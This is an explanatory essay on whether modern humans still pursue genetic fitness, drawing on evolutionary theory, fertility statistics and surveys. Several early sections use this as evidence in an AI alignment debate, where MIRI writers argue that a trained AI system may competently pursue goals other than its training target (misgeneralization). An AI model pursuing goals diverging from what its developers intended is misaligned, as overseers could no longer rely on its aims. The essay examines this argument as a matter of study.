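# Evidence that modern humans still pursue genetic fitness under novel conditions

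## What would it mean for people to pursue genetic fitness?

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when that trait causes its bearers to leave more descendants than others do. It shaped human bodies and human motives, including hunger, lust and parents' attachment to their children. For most of the species' history, those motives led fairly dependably to offspring. Then, within a few generations, people acquired reliable contraception, mass wealth, sperm banks, IVF and DNA tests. None of these existed while the motives evolved, and the literature on this subject treats them together as novel conditions. Under these conditions, people in many rich countries have fewer than two children each on average.

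How far human desires still lead to reproduction is a question for biology and demography, but it is also contested evidence about artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure. Several writers on AI risk treat human evolution as the only known case in which a similar process produced a general intelligence, and they point out that humans then pursued things other than genetic fitness. Whether the case supports so strong a lesson about AI depends on how far humans fall short of pursuing fitness, which in turn depends on what counts as pursuing it.

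### Fitness, relative and inclusive

Fitness is the expected number of copies of an individual's genes passed to later generations, compared with others in the population. The number of children is the usual rough measure. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in defining fitness as a property of an animal's design, namely the average number of offspring that animals of that design would have. Someone killed by lightning at nineteen may therefore have had high fitness. A person's realised fitness is the number of descendants they actually leave, whatever they wanted.

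The comparison with others matters just as much. Suppose one in every hundred copies of a gene is a new variant, and people with one copy of it raise 2.1 children on average, while people without it raise 2.0. Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting any particular copy from a parent, so on average an old copy leaves one copy of itself in the next generation and a new copy leaves 1.05. The ratio of new to old therefore grows by 5% a generation (assuming that a second new copy adds the same 5% again). It starts at 1 to 99. After 94 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, it has grown about 98-fold, and the two variants are about equally common. After another 94 generations, the old variant is about as rare as the new one was at the start.

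This calculation doesn't require the population to grow. The new variant would spread at the same pace if everybody had twice as many children (4.2 for carriers and 4.0 for everyone else), or half as many, in which case the population would shrink. The pace depends on relative fitness, which here is 1.05 for carriers and 1 for everyone else.

A variant can also be copied through relatives, who often carry it through a common ancestor. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, showed how to count both routes. An individual's inclusive genetic fitness is the number of adult offspring they produce, excluding whatever part of that number is due to other people's help or harm, plus their effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling, an eighth for a cousin). People often forget to exclude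 the effects of others' help or harm. An aunt gets credit only for the nieces who exist because of what she did, and that credit is weighted by relatedness.

Biologists usually summarize this result as Hamilton's rule. A variant that makes its carriers more likely to help relatives will spread when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. If a woman forgoes one child and her sister raises three more as a result, *rB* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the variant spreads. If she does the same for a cousin, *rB* is 0.375 and the variant dies out. It would spread only if the cousin gained more than eight children.

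Hamilton concluded from this that selection will tend to produce a creature that "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". A good deal of later argument has been about the word "appears".

### Executing adaptations

In the 1980s a number of anthropologists and behavioural ecologists expected people to behave in ways that raised their fitness in their present surroundings, and they counted offspring to check. Robin Dunbar, for example, suggested that the variety of social arrangements within a species could come from a single underlying rule, something like "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

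Symons replied that no brain could run on such a rule. It would be like a chess program whose only instruction was to win, which would have no way to choose a move. Selection can instead build mechanisms for particular problems, such as recognizing a face, choosing food, or finding some potential mates more attractive than others. Each mechanism spread because it helped its bearers reproduce in the past, and it now operates whether or not it still helps them reproduce.

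The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made the same case in *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides 1990). They argue that because evolution and the goal-seeking parts of the mind both work by feedback, people easily confuse the two and conclude that organisms seek fitness because selection favours it. Their best example concerns incest. Children who spend their first years in close daily contact tend to feel no sexual interest in one another later. Among foragers such companions were often siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and those children too grew up without sexual interest in each other, though they would have made suitable partners. The same mechanism was at work, but it no longer prevented inbreeding because the children were unrelated.

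Novel conditions can also arise without wealth or modern medicine. Symons cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest. About half of the men smoked tobacco or cannabis, and some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours, and walk back with enough to last twelve hours. Smokers ended up with fewer goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. A researcher who expects people to maximize fitness would have to look for a hidden benefit in smoking. Symons instead explains it by the drugs' effect on brains that evolved without them.

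Tooby and Cosmides later summarized the distinction by saying that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it to new readers in a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which uses taste buds as its example. Taste buds steered people to sugar and fat when both were scarce, and they still do now that ice cream is cheap and the excess is harmful.

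*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) offers a historical explanation of why selection, which favoured only fitness, left people without any desire for it. Brains that learned from reward came millions of years before brains that could plan. An animal that cannot foresee winter cannot eat fat in order to survive it, so selection favoured animals that enjoyed fat. When planning evolved, it served the rewards already in place, because rebuilding the system around one abstract goal would have required many coordinated changes at once, and selection proceeds by small ones. The goal would also have been of little use without extensive knowledge of what causes reproductive success, most of which biologists worked out only in the last century. Humans therefore ended up with many separate motives, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

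Symons and Yudkowsky agree that humans are not general fitness-maximizers, but disagree about whether such a creature could exist. Symons holds that it is impossible even in theory. Yudkowsky thinks a creature could in principle eat, mate and babysit purely because it had reasoned that these things spread its genes, but that evolution had no easy path to it. On Symons's view, the absence of such people tells us rather little, since there was never an alternative, whereas on Yudkowsky's it is a result of which paths were easy for evolution to take.

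Neither view establishes how well people's behaviour serves their genetic fitness today. According to Tooby and Cosmides, behaviour remains adaptive to the extent that the present resembles the past in the ways that a given adaptation depends on. The degree of resemblance will differ from one desire to the next. Symons says that someone who thinks this way need not expect people to behave maladaptively in new environments. The claim that "humans execute adaptations" is therefore compatible with behaviour that falls far short of maximizing fitness or only slightly short, and anyone who offers it as proof that people no longer pursue fitness still has to measure the shortfall.

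### The claim that human goals came apart from fitness

The best-known statement of the AI argument is *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism by Yudkowsky, published in 2022, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *AGI Ruin* treats fitness as the "loss function" of human evolution. A loss function is the score that a training process pushes a system to improve.

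In point 15, Yudkowsky writes that human behaviour fell out of line with fitness late and quickly, not when farming began. On his account, a burst of technology, including contraception, came too fast for selection to respond. People were also reflecting on themselves more and absorbing more from culture, and many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. In point 16, he writes that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", and concludes that training hard on an exact and simple target does not give the trained system that target as its own goal.

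Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the comparison more vividly the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. Apes, he writes, eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could hardly do either for the sake of their genes, since they cannot reason about genes. Humans can reason about genes but still do not eat or have sex for their genes' sake. They "invent condoms", and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate their fitness by hand. Soares concludes that humans' abilities carried over into new conditions but their alignment with genetic fitness did not.

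The pattern both writers describe is called misgeneralization. A learner misgeneralizes when it competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the selected or trained goal only in the old conditions. A couple who use contraception without error for twenty years, and enjoy the sex, may well be misgeneralizing. A couple who fail to conceive because they misunderstand the timing of ovulation are not, because their failure comes from a mistake rather than from competent pursuit of a different goal.

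Read at their strongest, these passages claim that human goals have diverged almost completely from genetic fitness under novel conditions. We can call this the total-divergence claim. The rival view is that the divergence is only partial, with some desires still tracking fitness and others competing with them.

The wording varies more than the label suggests, though. Hardly anyone denies that people do not explicitly pursue fitness. The claim that alignment "broke" is much stronger. In point 21 of the same MIRI list, the claim is only that human motivation "no longer adhered very well" to fitness, which a defender of the partial miss could accept. Neither writer denies that people love their children, and *Thou Art Godshatter* lists that love among the shards. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between the weaker and stronger claims.

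### Four senses of "still pursuing fitness"

The claim that people still pursue fitness can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People pursue genetic fitness as an **explicit aim** if they know what it is and try to raise their own. Yudkowsky notes that nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, which makes this a very demanding standard to apply to earlier people. A king who schemed for an heir of his own blood wanted something close to genetic fitness without having the concept. What people say about their aims is weak evidence, because they can say it without giving anything up. Stronger evidence comes from people who give up a good deal to spread their genes and get none of the ordinary rewards, such as sex or a child to bring up.

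**A proximate desire close to fitness.** A proximate desire is a want that people feel for its own sake and that tended to raise fitness in the past. Some of these desires are closer to fitness than others. The taste for sugar is far from it, lust used to be quite close, the wish for a child is closer, and the wish for a child of one's own genes is closer still. Novel conditions help researchers because they separate things that used to come together. Contraception separates sex from children, and adoption separates children from genes. When people can have one without the other, what they choose and pay for is good evidence of which they wanted. It also matters where the desire stops. A couple who long for a child, have two and want no more had a real desire for children, but it stopped well before the point where more children would no longer have raised their fitness.

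Pursuing fitness could mean having **high realised fitness**, which is measured by counting descendants. Relative fitness averages one in every population by definition, so judging that modern people as a whole do badly requires another benchmark, such as the number of children they could have raised. Counts are also weak evidence of motives. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, as Symons remarks, but it would be odd to infer that they step aside for the sake of their descendants. Low counts can mislead about what a trait does, too. Fever may well protect mammals from infection, yet the animals with the highest fevers could easily leave the fewest young because they are the sickest.

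**The success of the whole population.** Tooby observed to Symons that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, given how many more of them there are now than before it. Some critics of the AI argument use the same fact. It does rule out the most extreme form of total divergence, since a species that had lost all interest in reproducing would not number in the billions. But it is weak evidence about goals, because a population with more food and fewer infant deaths will grow even if its members want no more children than their ancestors did. Growth that everyone shares also gives no variant an advantage, as the calculation with the two variants showed.

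Aiming to spread one's genes is different from succeeding, since a man who explicitly hopes to found a dynasty may die childless and a couple who never think about their genes may raise nine children. Symons points out that people in industrial societies typically have far fewer children than they could, and that they do so knowingly, since everyone has heard of a couple of ordinary means with a very large family and few choose to copy them. This is strong evidence against an explicit aim of maximising fitness, and against high realised fitness if the benchmark is what people could achieve. But it is almost no evidence about another sense of pursuing fitness, which is whether these people badly want the two children they do have.

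### Why selection does not show pursuit

Evidence that selection is still acting on living people mostly doesn't show whether they pursue genetic fitness. Geneticists can test whether some variants are spreading because their carriers have more children. Suppose they find the variant from the earlier calculation, whose carriers have 2.1 children instead of 2.0. It might make carriers long for babies, or it might make them forget to take the pill. It would spread equally far in 94 generations either way, because selection acts on any heritable difference in reproduction, including one caused by accidental births, whether or not anyone wants children.

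Tooby and Cosmides add that selection going on today helps to build the adaptations of future people, but it cannot explain the desires of people already alive, because those desires are the product of past selection.

The opposite inference also fails. If everyone had an equally strong, genetically based wish for children, that wish would produce no heritable differences in family size, so a study of present-day selection would not detect it, however much it governed people's lives. Selection that consistently favours a trait tends to use up the heritable variation in it, so one might expect little of that variation to remain in the desires that mattered most to reproduction.

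Such studies can show which way human desires are changing, provided that researchers also learn how the spreading variants work. If the variants spread by strengthening the wish for children, later generations will want children more, whereas variants that spread by making people careless with contraception will make later generations more careless.

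## How far do people fall short of the fitness they could have?

The strongest evidence for the total-divergence claim is how few children people now have. Demographers measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. Where few children die and nobody migrates, a population keeps its size at a rate of about 2.1. The extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth.

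South Korea's fertility rate is far below replacement level. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.80 children per woman for 2025, up 0.05 from the year before. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) gives 0.9 for July to September 2026. Even after this recovery, the country has less than half the births it would need to keep its size. At a steady 0.9, a hundred young South Koreans, half of them women, would have 45 children and about 20 grandchildren.

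Rates this low are partly due to women having children later. When women postpone births, the rate drops for some years even if each woman eventually has as many children as before, and it recovers when the postponed births arrive. South Korean women who gave birth in 2025 were 33.8 years old on average. But low fertility is too widespread and has lasted too long for delay to explain most of it. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, report that more than half of countries are below replacement, and they expect the global rate to fall to 2.0 by the end of this century.

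Infertility doesn't explain much of it either. Henneberg and Rühli estimate that about 5% of couples were infertile or childless before industrialization and that more than 10% are now, though researchers measure this in different ways. If one couple in ten could not have children, the average number of children per couple would fall by a tenth, much less than the drop of half when the average goes from four children to two.

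Fitness is relative, so a South Korean woman with two children is doing well at current birth rates. She has more than twice the average number, and her genes are becoming more common. She falls short only when compared with the number of children she could have raised.

### Two children or six

People much poorer than most couples in rich countries today have often raised six children or more. Henneberg and Rühli put the average at about six in a rural Catholic community in nineteenth-century Poland, and at about ten among the Hutterites, a religious community that tried to have large families. Their figures from Poland in the 1970s allow a closer comparison, between 28 women in rural Chmielno, who averaged 6.4 children, and 31 primary-school teachers in a small town, who averaged 2.65. The samples are tiny, but it seems unlikely that the villagers had much more money than the teachers.

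Suppose a couple with ordinary means has two children but could have raised six to adulthood. With two children, each parent passes on an average of one copy of each of their genes, enough to replace their own, whereas with six they would pass on three. The number of copies in later generations depends on how many children the descendants have.

| | Two children, and two for each descendant | Six children, but two for each descendant | Six children, and six for each descendant |
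|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | 24 | 216 |

If the descendants of the large family have ordinary families themselves, the ratio stays at 3 to 1 in every generation. If they all have six children too, it grows to 9 to 1 among the grandchildren and 27 to 1 among the great-grandchildren. The lower ratio is much more realistic, since people who grow up in very large families in modern countries have only slightly more children than others. It is also a fairer measure of what the couple themselves gave up. By this measure, they reach about a third of the fitness they could have.

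The figure is rough. A couple with two children who could have raised ten reach only a fifth of their potential. A couple who start at 33 might not be able to have six children, although they could often have started earlier. A man could have more children than any couple could, since he could also donate sperm, which very few men do.

### Do small families pay off later?

The calculation assumes that a child from a two-child family will have no more children than a child from a six-child family. Some biologists have doubted this, with good reason. Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, points out that an animal that bred as fast as it physically could would not succeed. Its young need food and protection, and a parent with too many may lose most of them.

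The trade-off is easy to write down. Let a couple have a fixed budget *I* and spend *x* on each child, so that they have *I*/*x* children. Let *s*(*x*) be the number of grandchildren that each child goes on to provide. The couple's total number of grandchildren is then

(*I*/*x*) × *s*(*x*).

Spending 10% more on each child means having about 9% fewer children, so it is worthwhile only if each child then produces at least 10% more grandchildren. When food is short and many children die, a little extra spending can easily do that, and the best family size may be well below the largest possible. Once nearly every child survives and can afford to start a family, extra spending adds very little to *s*, and the best family size is about the largest the couple can keep healthy.

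There is some evidence that the trade-off used to matter. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to count each woman's children and grandchildren. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), they report a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children later reproduced.

Several theorists have extended the idea to modern families. In their models, a small family leaves each child richer and better educated, the advantage passes down the generations, and the line eventually has more descendants than a larger family would have produced. But the advantage would have to be large. In the example above, each of the two children would need to have six children for the parents to have as many grandchildren as they would have had with the larger family.

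Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested this defence in 1995 on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If small families were the better strategy, men who grew up in them should have had more children than men who grew up in large ones. The men from small families had more education and income, but not more children. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues cite this result in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002) as evidence that people's fertility no longer maximizes their fitness.

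The Albuquerque test covered only men and one generation of offspring. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, also object that Kaplan's team recruited the men opportunistically, at service stations. Their own test is much better. They began with 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their biological descendants up to the end of 2009. By then, nearly all their grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born.

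To combine overlapping generations, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates, and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person. For instance, a great-granddaughter expected to have two more children would add 2 × 1/8, or 1/4. The sum over all descendants was the person's estimated long-term fitness.

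Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children, up to the largest families, in both higher and lower social classes. The original group averaged 1.7 children each, well below the number that would have maximized their estimated fitness. The number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in estimated fitness, a correlation of 0.84. The number of grandchildren correlated with it even more strongly, at 0.97.

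Small families brought the social advantages that the theorists expected. People from families of seven or more children had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, and they were much less likely to go to university. Slight differences persisted among their grandchildren. But these advantages did not lead to more descendants. Although the children of the largest families were somewhat more likely to die young, they still had slightly higher estimated fitness than the children of the smallest.

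The advantage of coming from a small, well-placed family fades quickly over the generations. The social class of the original group's parents explained 11.2% of the variation in education among their children, 3.2% among their grandchildren and 1.6% among their great-grandchildren. The size of the parents' family explained 2.0%, 1.1% and 0.3%. Having a small family could still increase fitness later, perhaps in a famine or war that only well-placed families survive, and four generations of peaceful Swedish life can't rule that out. But the catastrophe would have to come soon, before the advantage faded.

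A more serious worry is that couples choose their own family size. Those who have six children may be unusually healthy or unusually good at managing a crowded house, and a couple who stopped at two might have done less well with six. This could make Goodman's line steeper than it would be for an average couple, but it seems unlikely to hide a benefit of small families big enough to make two the best number.

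### Why the gap opened

Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both studies. For most of the human past, wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed woman conceived again sooner after a birth than a hungry one. Parents also had to decide how long to go on feeding and teaching each child, and selection made them sensitive to how much the child would benefit from learning. Together, these mechanisms led people with more resources to leave more descendants.

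Money breaks the link between resources and fertility, because ovaries don't respond to wealth. The psychological mechanism still works, but in an economy where each additional year of education raises wages, it leads people to invest more in each child, want fewer children, and spend longer on their own training before having any. Some start so late that they have fewer children than they intended.

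According to Kaplan's theory, people now pursue wealth and standing, for themselves and their children, instead of a larger number of descendants. The theory is that selection gave people this desire because wealth and standing led to surviving grandchildren for a very long time. The Swedes with small families had fewer descendants, but those descendants did better at school and earned more, which is what such a desire aims at. These parents fail to maximize fitness in a rather specific way, by still working hard for their children's success after that success has stopped producing grandchildren.

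Parents' own views of what children cost fit this account fairly well. In *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, Lawson and Mace (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers in a British study felt the greatest economic strain when they had a second child. With each later child, wealthier and better-educated mothers felt the greatest strain. This makes sense if mothers were considering the expense of giving the new child the same upbringing as their other children, but not if they were considering only food and clothing.

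### The puzzle of high status

If people used their resources to have more descendants, those with the most resources should have the most children. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, argued that in modern societies they have fewer than others, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the evolutionary study of human social behaviour. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit his challenge with drawing evolutionary biologists to study the fall in fertility. *Offspring* (2003), a volume from the US National Academies, describes an almost universal pattern in which richer and better-educated couples have fewer children than poorer ones.

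Vining's point is different from the one about Sweden. He was worried about how family size varies with wealth. Even if every family in a population is small, the rich could still have the largest ones. If the people with the best chance of raising many children have the fewest, it seems that nothing in their motives is pushing them to use that chance.

Wealthier men used to have more children than poorer men. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on some 15,000 wills that English men left between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. More children of the poor died, and women tended to prefer men with resources. Preindustrial records from other countries show the same pattern, but the relationship between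 wealth and number of offspring generally turned negative as countries industrialized. Researchers have attributed the change to falling child mortality, birth control, and women's education and paid work.

The English wills also suggest some caution about the benchmark. The richest men must have had far more than twice the wealth of the poorest, but they did not have far more than twice as many children. Marrying one wife at a time limited a rich man's family to the number of children one woman could bear. So part of the gap between actual and possible fitness existed long before reliable contraceptives were sold.

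More recently the ranking has begun to turn back. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the link between status and number of children seems to be becoming positive again in a number of rich countries, and they suggest that family policy, flexible work and more helpful fathers have made careers and children easier to combine. (Whether genes that go with education are still becoming rarer is a separate matter.)

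The best evidence comes from Sweden, where tax registers let researchers follow income over most of a lifetime. Income in a single year can mislead, since a well-paid woman at home with a baby will look poor. In *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, Kolk (2023) therefore added up the income that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to age 60. Men with more income had more children in every cohort. In *Income and fertility*, a summary of the work for N-IUSSP, Kolk reports that the number of children men have rises steadily across the income scale. Richer women had fewer children than poorer women in the older cohorts, but more in the younger ones.

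Part of this relationship comes from how income is measured. Kolk's measure of disposable income includes transfers that parents receive because they have children, such as child support and parental insurance (Stockholm University, *Swedes with high incomes have more children*, 2022). Kolk finds a weaker relationship for earnings, which exclude these transfers. It is still positive for men, though, and the transfers can't explain that. Fatherhood might lead men to work harder, women might prefer to have children with men who earn more, or men might wait until they can afford a family.

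Silva followed Swedes from age 18 until they became parents and found that higher income was associated with a greater chance of having a first child. This association grew stronger between 1969 and 2009. The finding suggests that much of the effect comes from whether people become parents at all. Goodman and colleagues similarly found that, among men born earlier in the century, those from poorer homes had fewer children, largely because more of them had none.

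The pattern is less clear in other countries. *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, an analysis of national surveys in Japan, found that men with university degrees were more likely to have children in every cohort except the oldest, born in 1943–1947. Women with degrees were less likely to have children if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but not if they were born in the next cohort. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher status in Chile had fewer children.

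These results resolve much of Vining's puzzle for men, and some of it for women in the Nordic countries. They don't explain why people who could support six children have two. A rich man with three children has more than a poor man with one, as an evolutionary biologist would predict, but he still has far fewer than he could support.

### Men's status and potential conceptions

Pérusse approached Vining's puzzle differently, by measuring men's sexual behaviour separately from how many children they had. For *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), he collected data on the status, sexual behaviour and children of a sample of French-Canadian men. Status did not correlate with their number of children. He then used how often the men had sex to estimate their potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions they could have expected if nobody had used contraception.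 Higher-status men had much higher potential fertility, and status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in it.

Pérusse concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high status would still bring men many more children. On this reading, the old motives are intact. Men still strive for status, and women still favour and have sex with men who have it, but the sex no longer leads to more children.

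The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 62% is the highest figure he obtained rather than a typical one, and it relies on the men's own reports of their sex lives. The sample may also have over-represented richer and better-educated men. Sexual behaviour would also be different in the imagined world without contraception, because people who knew that sex would probably lead to a baby would have less of it, or have it with different partners.

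Even if Pérusse is right, both sides of the dispute can use the result. It counts against the idea that modern life has disrupted human motives, since the link between status and mating looks much as it does in many traditional societies. But it also resembles what Soares meant when he wrote that humans "invent condoms". The men kept the desire that used to produce children and satisfied it without fathering any more children. Counts of sexual acts can't show whether they also wanted children.

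## Do people want children, or only sex?

Contraception lets people have sex for decades without having a child, so how they use it makes it easier to judge whether they want children as well as sex.

Suppose sexual desire were the only evolved human desire that led to babies. Raising children takes money, sleep and years of work, so people who didn't want them would stop having them as soon as they could. A few births would still happen by accident. If one couple in a hundred conceived each year despite using contraception, the average over 25 years would be a quarter of a child per couple. Even South Korea's fertility rate of 0.80 children per woman is more than three times that.

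Hardly anyone says outright that people want only sex, and Yudkowsky himself counts love of children among the human desires. But the writer Kaj Sotala thinks the usual argument relies on the sex-only view. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) lists three things people want for their own sake: to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. If that is right, contraception cut the link between sex and babies but left the other two desires in place, so births should have fallen but stayed well above zero.

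### Births that people could have avoided

Romania's ban on abortion and contraception, which lasted from 1966 to 1989, was close to an experiment on this question. *The Real Fertility Crisis* (Chatata, Madise et al., 2025), a report for the UN's reproductive health agency UNFPA, gives the total fertility rate as 1.87 in 1966 and 3.59 in 1967. Romanians presumably had about as much sex in both years, so it seems that couples had been preventing nearly half of the births they would otherwise have had, and going ahead with the rest.

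Romania's fertility rate was below three again by 1970, although the abortion ban was still in force. Many women had unsafe abortions, which caused some 87% of maternal deaths by the time the policy ended. When abortion and contraception became legal again, the rate fell to 1.84 in 1990 and reached a low of 1.27 in 2001. So many Romanian women risked their lives to avoid unwanted births, but when women could avoid births safely, they still had between one and two children on average.

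Americans in their early forties have had access to modern contraception for their whole adult lives. *U.S. fertility reaches record low, but the full picture is more complicated* (2026), a news report on an analysis by the Pew Research Center, says that women aged 40 to 44 had had an average of 1.92 children by 2024. That figure has changed little since the early 1990s.

Some of these births were accidents. Chatata and colleagues estimate that roughly half of pregnancies worldwide are unintended, which challenges the view that people have children mainly because they want them. But this figure overstates the share of births that nobody wanted. Researchers usually count a pregnancy as unintended if it came too early, even when the couple wanted a child later. Abortion also ends many unintended pregnancies and few intended ones, so the intended share must be higher among births than among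 pregnancies. The worldwide figure also includes many women who have little control over contraception, and their pregnancies are weak evidence of what people do when they can choose.

An intended birth isn't always a wanted one, either. In a survey UNFPA ran for the same report, nearly one person in five had faced pressure to have children when they didn't want to (UNFPA, *The fertility fallacy*, 2025). Others may have children partly for practical reasons, such as care in old age. The persistence of births therefore refutes the view that people want only sex, but we need to know what people want before attributing all those births to a wish for children.

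### How many children people want

Whether people say they want children depends heavily on the question they are asked. Since 1936 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans what they think is the ideal number of children for "a family" to have. *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports that the average answer was 3.6 in the first poll and 2.7 in July 2025. In the latest poll, 40% chose two children, 27% chose three, and only 2% chose none.

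Gallup takes the gap between this ideal and the birth rate as a sign that practical difficulties stop people from having the children they want. The question doesn't really show this, because it asks about "a family" and not how many children the respondent wants. Someone who never wants children can still think that three is a good number for a family that does. Marian Starkey of the advocacy group Population Connection makes this objection in the title of her article *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility* (2022).

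Questions about intentions get lower numbers. The US government's National Survey of Family Growth asks people with a partner whether the two of them "intend to have a(nother) baby at some time", and if so how many, and asks single people about their own intentions. In *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* (2025), Pew Research Center added the answers to the number of children that people already had. The average for adults aged 20 to 39 fell from 2.3 in 2012 to 1.8 in 2023. About a quarter of them neither had a child nor planned to have one, compared with the 2% in Gallup's poll who thought a childless family ideal.

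When people say how many children they intend to have, they have presumably considered their health, their income and whether they have someone to have a child with, so their answers are closer to forecasts than to wishes. The method also counts all existing children as planned, so a woman with one unplanned child who intends to have no more is recorded as planning one.

In late 2024, YouGov surveyed 14,256 adults online for UNFPA in 14 countries, including South Korea, Nigeria, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Sweden. The survey asked people about their own ideal number of children, and the most common answer in every country was two. The Moroccan sample included only married people, and the samples in several poorer countries had too many city-dwellers, but these biases are unlikely to explain why the answer was the same in all 14 countries.

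Chatata and colleagues report that 31% of respondents aged 50 and over had fewer children than they would ideally have chosen, 38% had the number they wanted, and 12% had more. The rest didn't know or wouldn't say. Nearly a quarter of adults of all ages had at some time wanted a child but felt unable to have one then, and over 40% of those people eventually gave up on having one.

According to Pew, American women aged 20 to 24 in 2002 had or planned an average of 2.4 children. Ten years later, women of the same generation had or planned 2.5. By 2023, when they were in their early forties, they had given birth to 1.9. The figures come from different samples of women, but they suggest that the generation ended up about half a child short of its plans.

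A gap of half a child between planned and actual family size is large for a country worried about its birth rate, but small compared with the shortfall in fitness. If an ordinary couple could raise six children, women who average 1.9 have about four fewer than they could, and having all the children they planned would close only about an eighth of that gap. The surveys are therefore good evidence that most people want children, and that most of them want about two.

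### People who have no children

People who want only two children can still want them strongly. One way to judge how strongly is to look at people who have reached, or nearly reached, the end of their fertile years without having children.

UNFPA has since run a much larger survey, of 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Among respondents aged 35 to 39 who had no children, 72% of the women and 79% of the men still wanted to become parents (UNFPA, *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting*, 2026). Of all respondents, 80% said the joy and happiness that children bring was a key reason for having them, while government encouragement and the needs of the future workforce ranked near the bottom (UNFPA, *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures*, 2026). This is consistent with people wanting children for their own sake, though few people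 would be likely to cite the labour market in a survey anyway.

These figures need some caution. The respondents came from commercial online panels, and UNFPA states that they don't represent the population of any country. At a United Nations press conference on the results, UNFPA's Alessio Cangiano added that in countries where few people are online, those who are tend to have higher social status. It also costs nothing to say that one would ideally like a child. (What people pay and endure for fertility treatment is better evidence of how much they want one.)

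A more careful American survey found much less longing for children. *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, Pew Research Center, 2024) reports on 2,542 people aged 50 and over who had never had children, drawn mostly from panels that recruit by random sampling of addresses. Only 38% said they had once wanted children, while 32% said they had never wanted any and 25% had not been sure. Some respondents may have forgotten that they wanted children at 35, or come to accept not having them. Still, much childlessness doesn't seem clearly voluntary or involuntary.

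Among childless people who had once wanted children, 51% said a major reason for not having any was that it just never happened, which suggests that some of them may not have wanted children badly. Not having found the right partner was a major reason for 41%, and infertility or another medical problem was one for a quarter.

Not finding a partner is different from preferring something else to children. Someone who looks for a spouse for fifteen years without finding one has failed to reach their goal, whereas misgeneralization requires competent pursuit of a different goal. Many people may be in this position. In UNFPA's larger survey, a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 who wanted to marry or live with someone were single and not dating.

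Money is harder to interpret. In the survey of 14 countries, 39% of people who had or wanted children said that financial limitations had led or would lead them to have fewer than they wanted. But YouGov asked what would lead them to have "fewer children than you initially desired", which assumes a shortfall, and put this question even to people who had as many children as they wanted. The share naming money was 58% in South Korea and 32% in Nigeria, a far poorer country where families are much larger. And the villagers of Chmielno managed to raise more than six children each. When a couple in a rich country say that they can't afford a third child, they usually mean that they couldn't also have the home, schooling and free time they want. That is a good reason, but it shows that their wish for another child is weaker than those other wishes combined.

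### The growing number who want none

The strongest survey evidence for the total-divergence claim comes from younger adults. Minkin and colleagues report that in 2023, 47% of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have children, up from 37% in 2018. In 2024 they asked 770 such people why. The most common major reason was that they just didn't want to, given by 57% overall (64% of women and 50% of men). 44% wanted to focus on other things, such as a career or their interests, and 36% said they couldn't afford a child. Only 13% gave infertility or another medical reason.

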